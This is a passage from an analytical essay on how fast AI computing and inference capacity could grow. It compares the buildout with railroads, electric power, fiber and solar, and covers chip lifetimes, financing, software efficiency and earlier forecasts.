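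Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers each used as much as Meta's average employee or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

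The upper figure is hard to believe as near-term demand. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 a day would cost their employers about $1 trillion over 250 working days. Apple's $300 was also a spending limit, and most of its engineers may have spent much less. The lower figure is more plausible, and the chips of late 2025 could have met that demand even with the longest requests.

OpenAI researchers' use of programming agents has grown even faster, recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. The researchers don't pay for what they use, and their usage suggests how much people might want to use good tools that are free to them.

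More tokens also don't necessarily mean more work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. If tokens per task double, a customer's demand will appear to double even if they want the same amount of work, and a fixed fleet of chips will support half as many AI workers.

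The estimate of 10× a year could therefore overstate growth in demand for AI labor, because of longer reasoning and search summaries that take little computing, or understate it, because customers had to wait or use a smaller model. Providers' behavior is more direct evidence that capacity was tight. By May 2026 Anthropic was reducing customers' usage limits at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times. This suggests a shortage at peak hours, although plenty of chips may still have been available at night for work that could wait.

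## Where the AI buildout differs from the earlier ones

By 2026 AI companies were rationing capacity at busy hours, whereas most of the earlier builders spent at least part of their history looking for customers. The table compares the cases, using annual output for wafers and aircraft, monthly capacity for packaging, and installed stock for the rest unless marked otherwise.

| Buildout | Unit | Starting size | Fastest sustained growth per year | Lead time | What set the pace | How growth ended |
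|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electric power, 1902–1929 | Gigawatts | 3 | 1.10× | Years for a large plant | Customers, especially factories | Depression, spare capacity |
| US electric power, 1950–1960 | Gigawatts | 69 | 1.09× | Years for a large plant | Demand | Slowed as prices rose in the 1970s |
| US electric power, 1999–2003 | Gigawatts | 786 | 1.05× | Short, using gas turbines | Demand | Excess capacity |
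| China's electric power, 2000–2024 | Gigawatts | 319 | 1.10× | No good estimate | Demand | Still growing |
| US long-distance fiber, 1997–2001 | Fiber miles | 3.4 million | 1.50× | Under five years for a national network | Financing, then customers | Crash and bankruptcies |
| Silicon wafers, worldwide, 2000–2025 | Million square inches | 5,550 | 1.03× (average) | Two to three years for a fab | Demand and cautious chipmakers | Still growing, with slumps |
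| TSMC's advanced packaging, 2023–2026 | Wafers | 14,500 | 2.1× | About a year | Machines and floor space | Still growing |
| Hyperscale data centers, 2013–2019 | Sites | 170 | 1.18× | One to two years | Demand | Spending sped up with AI |
| Solar power, worldwide, 2000–2017 | Gigawatts | About 1 | 1.4× | Short | Price and subsidies | Still growing, but more slowly |
| Electrolysers, worldwide, 2021–2023 | Gigawatts | 0.6 | 1.24× | Years, and usually late | Lack of buyers | Still very small |
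| US aircraft, 1939–1944 | Aircraft | 6,000 | 1.74× | A year or more for a new factory | Factories and workers | End of the war |
| AI computing, since the end of 2024 | H100-equivalents | 5 million | 3.0× in 2025 (additions 2.5×) | Up to two years for the largest sites | Packaging, then memory and wafers | Still growing |

### What the cases have in common

Output usually grew faster than the equipment that produced it, as with American electricity before 1929 and cloud data centers in the 2010s. AI fits this pattern, since OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than its power capacity. The pattern fails when new equipment runs for fewer hours than the old, as solar farms do.

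Percentage growth usually fell as the total grew, as it did for American power plants and solar panels. But long-distance fiber and hyperscalers' capital spending both started growing faster when they were already large, because a new belief about demand brought in much more money. So a large base doesn't guarantee slow growth.

Weak demand slowed or ended most of the buildouts that are over. Their growth rates therefore reflect demand more than how fast anyone could build, and they probably understate how fast AI computing capacity can grow while demand for chips exceeds supply.

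Cloud companies can point to sales as evidence of demand, which is better evidence than the fiber companies ever had. Fiber companies also believed that demand was almost unlimited, but they relied on a false traffic statistic. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, and that Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet booked. However, some of these sales depend on AI developers that are spending investors' money, and part of Google's growth came from selling its own chips.

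### Equipment that wears out in years

Railroad property lasted about fifty years on average, according to *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"* (Ulmer 1960). Kshirsagar gives a life of forty to fifty years for the power plants of the 1920s and 1930s, and only one to three for AI chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assumes that servers and networking equipment last six years and data centers 7 to 40, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, so roughly a third went to longer-lived assets.

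The estimates range from one to six years partly because they answer different questions. Kshirsagar asks how long a chip can compete with the newest ones, but a company short of capacity has good reason to keep running chips that can no longer compete. Alphabet's six years is an accounting assumption, and most of its AI chips are too new to test it.

How long servers and networking equipment last greatly affects how quickly companies must earn back their cost. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% goes to this equipment, it needs to recover about $22 billion a year over a six-year life, or $43 billion a year over a three-year life.

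Frequent replacement also has an advantage. Computing per watt at OpenAI has improved by about a third each year. At that pace, replacing all the chips in a data center after five years would provide about four times as much computing from the same power supply. Fiber companies could make similar upgrades by putting new lasers on old cable, but railroads could not do this with their track.

The short lives of AI chips would make a crash more damaging, however. Much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use, while Kshirsagar expects that a failed data center full of two-year-old H100s would be worth comparatively little. That estimate may be too pessimistic about the whole site, because the building and its grid connection would still be valuable to anyone with newer chips.

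For the next few years, short chip lives favor faster growth than past infrastructure achieved, because new chips are much better and few old ones need replacing yet. Later, short lives will slow growth as replacements take a larger share of production.

### Buyers who can pay in advance

Early electric utilities sold to thousands of factories and millions of households, none of which could have paid for a new turbine plant. Today five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they can commit to very large purchases. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. That is six times what TSMC spent on factories and equipment over five years, although Alphabet's commitments cover more than chips.

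Customers can also pay for equipment directly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that some of Oracle's cloud customers prepay or supply their own chips. This lets Oracle build more than its own budget would allow. It can also reassure chipmakers and turbine makers that are wary after earlier gluts.

But customers can back out of a commitment before they pay, as American utilities did when they cancelled dozens of reactor orders in the late 1970s. A supplier that expands for five customers is in serious trouble if two of them cancel, so cautious suppliers will want payment in advance.

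The supply of memory chips takes years to expand, so when several rich companies want the same chips, they mostly bid up the price. Alderson notes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. New memory fabs will add little supply before late 2027 or 2028.

Prepayment is therefore a reason to expect faster growth than in the past from about 2028 onward. Before then, it mainly determines who gets the existing supply.

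### Modular buildings and on-site power

A company can open a data center one hall at a time and work on many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites for Anthropic that range from 168 to 430 megawatts of computing load and total 1.43 gigawatts. Several developers are building them in parallel, each using land, permits and power connections it had already arranged. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, the tenant starts paying rent as each building is finished.

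Fiber networks and solar farms were also modular, so their growth rates of 1.50× and 1.4× already include the advantage of modular construction. Modular data centers make buildings less likely to be the bottleneck, but they don't speed up the construction of fabs.

On-site power can save more time, because it avoids the long wait for a grid connection. SpaceXAI started Colossus 1 partly on gas turbines brought in on trailers. In 1909 American factories still generated most of the power for their own motors, but they later switched to utilities, which were cheaper. An AI company may not care much about the higher price of on-site power, since power is a small part of a data center's cost and a year's delay leaves expensive chips idle.

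Gas turbines for data centers come from the same factories as everyone else's, so AI companies have to compete with utilities for them. Companies can also use smaller engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, which makes them less dependent on the turbine makers.

On-site power should still let AI data centers grow faster than the American grid for the next two or three years. After that, growth will depend more on whether manufacturers have expanded and whether utilities have caught up with their connection queues.

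### Competition with other industries

AI companies have grown quickly partly by taking supplies from other industries. Fiber builders had fewer opportunities to do this because optical fiber factories already sold most of their fiber to communications companies. Wartime production is a closer comparison, but the American government ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars, whereas AI companies have to outbid phone makers for memory and wafers.

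According to Wachter and Wachter, the five largest spenders' capital budgets were equivalent to 3.3% of American private fixed investment in 2022 and are forecast to reach 13.7% in 2026 and 19.2% in 2027. These percentages overstate the companies' share of American investment because they include spending abroad, but the increase is real. In the fourth quarter of 2025, corporate equipment investment would have fallen without AI.

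Competition for shared resources can eventually hurt AI companies too. AI servers need ordinary processors like Intel's as well as AI chips, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that shortages of packaging, memory and other parts were holding back Intel's shipments. Construction workers are another shared resource, and Alderson lists them alongside power, memory and computing hardware as causes of data center delays.

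AI still uses a small share of many inputs, which leaves plenty of room to take more plain silicon, but much less room to take more high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced wafers. Diverting supplies from other uses can keep AI growing faster than the factories that supply it until about 2028. Growth should then move closer to the rate at which suppliers add capacity, which in the past was much slower.

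### Local opposition

Many American towns wanted railroads badly enough to help pay for them, and farmers formed cooperatives to bring in electricity. Local support is harder to win for data centers, which employ few people once built and may serve people hundreds of miles away. Residents also worry about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, with various restrictions on construction, and Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. On-site gas turbines could strengthen opposition, since they supply a data center's power by putting a source of pollution next to residents.

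Forty-one measures cover a very small part of the United States, which has more than 3,000 counties. Developers can often build elsewhere, as cloud companies did when Singapore and part of northern Virginia ran short of capacity. But besides local approval, a site needs a lot of available power, fiber connections and enough construction workers. Places with all three are much rarer than empty land, and a rejection at one of them could delay a project by a year or more.

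Opposition probably won't slow growth much through 2027, because most of the sites due to open by then already have land and permits. It could matter more for sites opening from 2028 onward, particularly if restrictions spread from towns to states. The effect would be smaller worldwide than in any one state, but most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States.

### Spending as a share of the economy

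People often compare AI with earlier booms by dividing spending by GDP, but popular estimates disagree. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* (Tunguz) puts railroad spending at 6.0% of GDP in 1870. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) gives a peak of nearly 5% and an average of about 2.5% in the 1870s and 1880s. Fortune (2025) quoted an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was about 20% of the railroad peak.

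Economic historians' estimates explain much of the disagreement about railroads. Ulmer estimated railroads' capital spending, excluding land, for each year from 1870. Robert Gallman estimated national output over the same period, and Rhode (2002) published the figures in *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909*. By these estimates, railroads' capital spending was 5.9% of output in 1871, 1.3% in 1875 and 3.9% in 1881. It averaged 4.7% over 1870–1873, close to Ahamed's peak, and 2.6% over 1870–1885, close to Ahamed's average.

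The estimates for single years are shaky. Rhode asks anyone using Gallman's series to include a warning: "These data were not constructed for analysis as annual series." Before 1912, Ulmer had samples of railroad spending for only about one year in three and used changes in track mileage to fill the gaps. When Ulmer tried this method on later years with known spending, its estimates were off by 12% on average and 46% in the worst year. Averages over nine years were more accurate, so the table uses two nine-year averages along with the four-year peak.

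| Buildout | Period | Spending as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, peak | 1870–1873 | 4.7% |
| Railroads | 1870–1878 | 2.8% |
| Railroads | 1877–1885 | 2.2% |
| Electric utilities | 1923–1927 | 0.8% |
| Telecommunications, peak | About 2000 | 1.2–1.5% |
| US computing infrastructure | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Five technology companies, worldwide | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |

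The electricity figure compares the $3.57 billion that utilities spent over those five years, a total Ulmer reproduces from their trade association, with national output of roughly $90 billion a year. In 1907 utilities spent about $126 million, or 0.4% of output. Neither figure includes the motors, wiring and appliances that customers bought, so electrifying the country cost considerably more than the utilities spent.

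Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the telecommunications peak at 1.2% in 2000, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. The lower figure matches the $121 billion that publicly traded telecom service companies invested that year. Ahamed's figure of nearly 5% for the same boom covers all information technology, including equipment unrelated to fiber.

The two figures for computing also measure different things. Epoch AI counts data center construction, networking equipment, and computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend, all within the United States. On this measure, the share doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%. Wachter and Wachter divide five companies' worldwide capital spending by American GDP, so their figure also includes foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses. For a similar reason, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026)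 warns against comparing company spending directly with GDP. Epoch AI's narrower figure is the better match for the railroad estimates.

By early 2026, computing infrastructure was taking a larger share of the economy than electric utilities did in the 1920s, about the same share as telecommunications at its peak, and less than a third of the railroads' share in 1870–1873. If spending kept growing 70% a year and GDP 5%, computing would reach the railroads' 4.7% of GDP in mid-2028. The five companies' worldwide spending would reach that share around the end of 2027.

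Spending could go above that level, since housing investment reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005, according to Slok, and AI could raise GDP itself. But railroad spending stayed near its peak for only a few years, and it never grew at anything like 70% a year for long from such a large base. The comparison is consistent with rapid growth in spending through about 2027 and suggests slower growth after that. Computing capacity could still grow faster than spending if chips keep improving.

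### From cash flow to borrowing

Railroads depended heavily on borrowed money. Ahamed writes that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom. In September 1873, Jay Cooke's bank failed after struggling to finance a new line to the Pacific, and investors lost confidence in the whole industry. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. By Ulmer's estimates, railroads' capital spending fell 75% between 1871 and 1875.

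Large technology companies had a much safer source of money, the cash left over from their existing businesses, but it stopped being enough in 2026. In the first nine months of the year, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow, according to Ehsan. Their capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so they can't free up much more money that way.

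Epoch AI found that the companies' capital spending had been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. The table starts with both at $750 billion in 2026 and extends them at those rates.

| Year | Capital spending (billions) | Operating cash flow (billions) | Gap (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $750 | $750 | $0 |
| 2027 | $1,275 | $923 | $352 |
| 2028 | $2,168 | $1,135 | $1,033 |

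The gap in 2027 looks manageable for some of the world's most valuable companies, but the 2028 gap is much harder to imagine. Total spending that year would be about half of the $4.3 trillion that all American businesses were investing annually in early 2026, according to Axios.

Analysts expect slower growth. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If operating cash flow kept growing 23% a year, it would overtake spending in 2029. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings also expects the companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to recover only around 2029. But analysts have underestimated spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

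So far, equipment shortages seem to have held back the biggest companies more than a lack of money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers of outside capacity were late, according to Fitzgerald. It also sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, but the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

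Lenders have also been willing to finance younger companies. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A separate company borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

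These loans are good evidence that money was available in 2026, but they also show how much of it depends on a few strong companies. Google supports the data center leases much as Broadcom supports the chips. If AI revenue disappointed, the developers, their suppliers and the hyperscalers could all run into trouble at once. Smaller cloud companies may already be closer to their limits. Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda rent out AI chips and lack the hyperscalers' other profits. In an article about a panel of their executives, The Information argues that capital is replacing computing hardware as the main bottleneck.

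Financing therefore seems unlikely to slow the largest companies much in 2027, unless investors suddenly lose confidence. From 2028 it could become the main limit on their growth, because continuing the recent trend would require about three times as much outside money as the year before. Investors are already nervous. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12%.

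A sudden loss of financing would also do more lasting damage to the AI buildout than it did to the railroads. The crash of 1873 set the American rail network back about five years, by Ahamed's estimate, but trains could keep using the existing track. After five years without new chips, AI companies would have to retire much of the computing capacity they started with.

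## How fast inference capacity could grow from here

The number of AI workers depends on how many chips companies install and on how much work they get from each one. Growth in inference capacity is the product of four factors:

growth in inference capacity = physical plant × performance per watt × share of chips used for inference × software efficiency

Each term is an annual growth factor. Physical plant means the gigawatts of AI chips in service, along with the buildings and electricity they need. Performance per watt is how much computing the chips do per gigawatt. The third factor covers chips that companies move from training to inference. The fourth covers models and programs that do the same work with less computing.

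The histories of power plants, fiber and solar panels are evidence only about the growth of physical infrastructure. They don't help predict how much better the next chip or model will be, so estimates of the other three factors have to come from AI data.

### The range from past growth rates

Three growth rates for physical infrastructure cover most of the earlier cases. Kramer and Haigh's rule for new energy technologies gives 1.26× a year, and wind and solar averaged 1.39× in their fastest years. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers grew fastest, at 2× a year between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Among the large older buildouts, only American wartime production grew nearly that fast.

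Dividing growth in computing power by growth in electric power gives the improvement in performance per watt. The supercomputers' computing power grew 2.5× a year while their power needs doubled each year, which implies a 1.25× annual improvement. OpenAI's figures imply 1.33×, and the records for the largest data center imply 1.43×. The average of the three is 1.34×.

Suppose an AI learns to do an accountant's whole job, but needs so much computing that the available chips can run only 100,000 copies. Running 10 million copies would take 100 times the capacity. At a constant growth factor g, the wait in years is

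ln 100 ÷ ln g

The table assumes that software doesn't improve and that companies don't move any chips from training to inference.

| Growth in physical plant | Growth in inference capacity | Increase over four years | Years until 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 1.7× | 8× | 8.8 |
| 1.39× | 1.9× | 12× | 7.4 |
| 2× | 2.7× | 52× | 4.7 |

If the AI accountant arrived at the end of 2026, there could be 10 million copies by 2031 at the fastest rate, but not until 2035 at the slowest.

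The fastest rate would be hard to sustain through 2029. AI data centers needed roughly 20 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If their demand doubled every year, they would need 320 gigawatts by the end of 2029, equal to a quarter of all American generating capacity in 2025. Builders would have to add 160 gigawatts in 2029 alone.

Chipmakers probably couldn't supply that many chips. If it takes three and a half EUV lithography machines to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year, the roughly 535 machines expected at the end of 2028 could supply about 153 gigawatts a year. Unless ASML builds more machines than expected or makes them faster, doubling through 2029 would take more than the whole fleet, even if none of it made chips for phones or ordinary computers.

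Growth could instead start fast and then slow down. If physical plant doubles each year for two years, while AI companies can still take supplies from other industries, and then grows 1.26× a year, about as fast as the stock of EUV machines, inference capacity would grow 20-fold in four years and 100-fold in seven.

### What the newest figures change

Physical plant has recently grown at close to the fastest of the three rates. Li found that computing power grew 2.6× in the latest year, and dividing by 1.34 gives about 1.9× for physical plant.

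Nvidia's sales don't yet show a slowdown. Its revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than a year of revenue at that quarter's rate. Not all of that is for parts, but it suggests that Nvidia has already arranged much of its supply for 2027. Revenue will be a less reliable guide to the number of chips, because Nvidia is also changing its prices to cover rising costs.

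The bigger change is in performance per watt. The 1.34× figure is based on H100-equivalents, but by Li's broader measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year. If physical plant grew 1.9× in that time, agentic work per watt grew about 2.4×.

If the 2.4× annual rate continued, the hundredfold increase would take 4.2, 3.8 or 2.9 years at the three rates of physical growth. But that rate comes from only one year and may not last.

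Rubin could produce at least one more large gain. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that Rubin systems process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on agentic programming tasks. If Rubin used a tenth of the electricity used for AI worldwide and were 30 times as productive per megawatt as everything else, total capacity for that kind of work would nearly quadruple. The real effect will be smaller, since "up to" describes the best case and Nvidia is advertising its own product.

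Rubin is also still a small part of the world's stock of AI chips, so most of the gain from it is still to come. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a price of $30 of chips per watt for the previous generation, and at that price Rubin's first $20 billion of sales would pay for about two-thirds of a gigawatt. An estimate of 2.4× for another year or two seems reasonable for agents, but 1.34× is safer over a decade.

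Long forecasts depend heavily on which of these figures is used. In May 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4× a year through 2032. If performance per watt grows 1.34× a year, AI would need about 5,300 gigawatts after six years, more than the combined generating capacity of the United States and China. If it grows 2.4× a year, AI would need about 160 gigawatts. Supplying 5,300 gigawatts in that time is close to impossible, while supplying 160 is difficult but possible, so whether the projection can be met depends mostly on chip design.

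### Moving chips to inference

Companies could also run more AI workers by training less. A developer that uses 40% of its chips for inference could double its inference capacity by raising the share to 80%, but it could only do this once. Spread over four years, the doubling would multiply inference capacity by an extra 1.19× a year.

Inference's current share of computing power is hard to estimate, partly because people define the line between training and inference differently. Dean projected how a leading developer would divide its computing power in 2027. About 6% would run AI researchers and 20% would serve customers. Another 20% would generate text for training new models, which is technically inference but doesn't serve customers. Experiments would take 35% and training runs 20%. Inference would therefore take 26% of the computing power, or 46% if generating training data counts.

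Reallocating existing chips could increase the capacity for a particular job by much more. In Dean's projection, 6% of a company's chips is enough to run about a million AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A company that valued their work above everything else could run ten times as many by giving them 60% of its chips, without building anything.

The leading developers also use only a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably used a little under half of the company's chips. Dean notes that Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Some of that capacity could move to AI workers if they earned more per chip.

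The number of AI accountants could therefore grow quickly at first, even in a year when construction was slow. Eventually AI lawyers and programmers would need the same chips, and moving chips between jobs wouldn't increase the total. Holding this factor fixed is reasonable for long forecasts of all AI work, but it understates how quickly the amount of AI work in a single valuable job could grow.

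### Better software

The evidence on software efficiency comes mostly from prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

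Other estimates vary widely. An older Epoch AI study of six benchmarks found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a decline of only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, while the Epoch study compared prices per token. This probably explains part of the difference, because a model that writes a long chain of reasoning can be cheap per token and still expensive per question.

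None of these figures can go straight into the growth product, because prices also fall for reasons other than software. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, and competition forces providers to accept lower profits. The software factor is what remains after removing both:

software efficiency = fall in price ÷ (gain in computing per dollar × fall in profit margins)

The product already includes better chips through performance per watt, so using the full 13-fold decline would count them twice. Dean expected the cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or by a factor of 1.35 a year. Dividing 13 by 1.35 to remove the chip gains leaves 9.6×. Over four years, counting those gains twice would make the capacity estimate 3.3 times too high. If performance per watt is set at 2.4×, the divisor needs to be larger than 1.35, because the memory and networking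 improvements included in that figure also helped to lower prices.

Profit margins are harder to remove. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that price cuts from competition will stop once providers can't lower prices further, while technical progress could continue for longer. It therefore looks at open models, which any company can run, and uses the lowest price any provider charges. These prices should be close to the cost of running the models.

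Dividing Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure of 5 by 1.35 gives 3.7. If competition alone lowered prices by a fifth each year, about 3× would remain for software. The software factor could therefore plausibly be 3× to 10× a year. The table shows how many years the hundredfold increase would take, again assuming performance per watt grows 1.34× a year.

| Growth in physical plant | No software gains | Software gains of 3× a year | Software gains of 10× a year |
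|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 8.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.39× | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2× | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

With software gains of even 3× a year, construction speed matters little. The slowest buildout reaches ten million AI accountants about seven months after the fastest, instead of four years after.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Developers can train a small model to do well on a benchmark, such as a science test, without giving it all the abilities that made the larger model useful, such as noticing an odd invoice or recovering from a mistake three hours into a task. Zhu's finding that the price of a completed task had stopped falling is also a reason for caution, although it covers many models and tasks at once.

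Customers may also prefer better workers to more workers. If employers always want the newest model, and each new model needs as much computing as the last, software gains will improve quality, and the number of copies will grow only as fast as the hardware. The software factor applies fully only when last year's model is good enough. It may be good enough for bookkeeping fairly soon, but this is less likely for research, where a slightly better worker can be worth much more.

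### When chips wear out

Retirements have barely affected AI computing capacity so far because most of it is new. When annual sales of computing power grow 2.5× per year, the last two years make up 84% of all computing power ever sold.

Slower growth would make retirements much more important. If chips last four years, this year's retirements equal the additions of four years ago. At a constant growth factor g, the share of new chips that merely replaces old ones is

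1 ÷ g⁴

If chips last four years, replacing old ones takes up under 3% of each year's additions when additions grow 2.5× a year, and 6% when they double. The share rises to 27% at 1.39× growth and 40% at 1.26×. Replacement chips can use the existing buildings and power connections, so they mostly add to demand on chip factories.

The effect is clearest if additions of computing power suddenly stop growing. In the table, additions grew 2.5× a year until they reached 100 units, and then stayed at that level.

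| Year | Added | Retired | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 100 | 3 | 162 | |
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 256 | 1.58× |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 340 | 1.33× |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 400 | 1.18× |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1.00× |

The stock of chips grows by more than half in the first year after sales level off, so AI companies could still run many more AI workers for a while. By the fourth year, new chips only replace old ones, and the stock stops growing.

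It is quite pessimistic to assume that annual additions of computing power will plateau, since chips keep improving. If performance per watt improves 1.34× a year, factories could deliver 100 units of computing power every year while making a quarter fewer gigawatts of chips each year. If they kept making the same number of gigawatts, annual additions of computing power would still grow 1.34× a year. The stock would then grow 1.79×, 1.56×, 1.44× and 1.34× over the four years, and would keep growing 1.34× a year for as long as chips kept improving at that rate.

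At that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly 16 years. An industry that stopped expanding would still run more AI workers every year, but their number would grow much more slowly than customers were used to.

### Published forecasts and their record

Forecasters have made similar calculations before, and some of their early predictions are now old enough to check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the boldest forecasts in 2024, in the "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training clusters to grow about 3× a year and total AI investment to double every year. With each dollar buying 35% more computing power every year, doubling investment makes computing power grow 2.7× a year, the same as the fastest case in the first table.

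In April 2025 Dean forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25× a year through 2027. He got this by multiplying 1.35× for better chips by 1.65× for greater production. Later that year, Patel and Dean considered what would happen if companies planned for spending to grow 30% a year but ended up wanting 40% growth. They meant this to illustrate how hard it is to catch up with demand, so it is a weaker test than the other two.

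| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster, around 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 in September 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster, around 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 gigawatt | 700,000 and 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle, more at Colossus 2 |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment, around 2026 | $500 billion | About $750 billion in total capital spending by five companies |
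| Dean: stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| Dean: growth in stock during 2025 | 2.1× | 3× |
| Dean: power at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 20 gigawatts |
| Patel and Dean: growth in spending | 30–40% a year to 2030 | About 70% a year so far |

These forecasts did well, and most of their errors were underestimates. Aschenbrenner's numbers for the largest clusters were very close. His investment figure was probably too low, although the five companies' total also includes non-AI spending.

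Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but partly because two errors cancelled out. His starting point of 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 was too high, since Epoch AI's later estimates imply fewer than 7 million, and he then underestimated growth. He forecasts 40 million for the end of 2026, which is close to the total of about 42 million that would result if the 16 million running at the end of 2025 grew by 2.6×.

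Dean also predicted that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production, and Epoch AI later concluded that they did in 2025. Aschenbrenner thought electric power would probably be the tightest constraint, though he named packaging and memory as the main limits on chips in the near term.

The companies that make the parts did worse. According to Dean, TSMC expected demand for AI chips to grow 1.5× a year and planned to expand packaging 1.6× a year, while SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow 1.6×. In 2025 packaging capacity grew about 1.9× and memory sales grew 1.94×, much closer to Dean's guess of about 2× for both. So suppliers' plans are a poor upper limit on what they will build once customers commit.

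Still, one or two years of accuracy are weak evidence that these forecasts will be right about 2030. They all assumed that a boom would continue, and it did, but such forecasts are accurate only until the trend changes. In the 1990s, the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was also roughly true for two years before it became wildly wrong.

Aschenbrenner's projections for 2030 are much more demanding. He projects that AI investment will reach $8 trillion that year, and that AI will use as much electricity as the whole United States produces now and four times TSMC's 2024 output of leading-edge chips. American electricity production averages about 485 gigawatts, so AI's power use would have to grow about 1.9× a year from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030. It is growing at that pace now, but the EUV calculation suggests that chipmakers couldn't sustain it with the machines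 they expect to have.

Patel and Dean also sketched two longer scenarios, an "AI winter" and "explosive growth". In the winter scenario, investment growth crashes around 2029, then settles at 5% a year from 2032. Even with 5% growth, if computing power per dollar improved 1.35× a year, companies would buy about 1.4 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. So as long as chips keep getting cheaper, the number of AI workers could keep growing substantially after a collapse in spending growth.

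### Whether past rates are a ceiling

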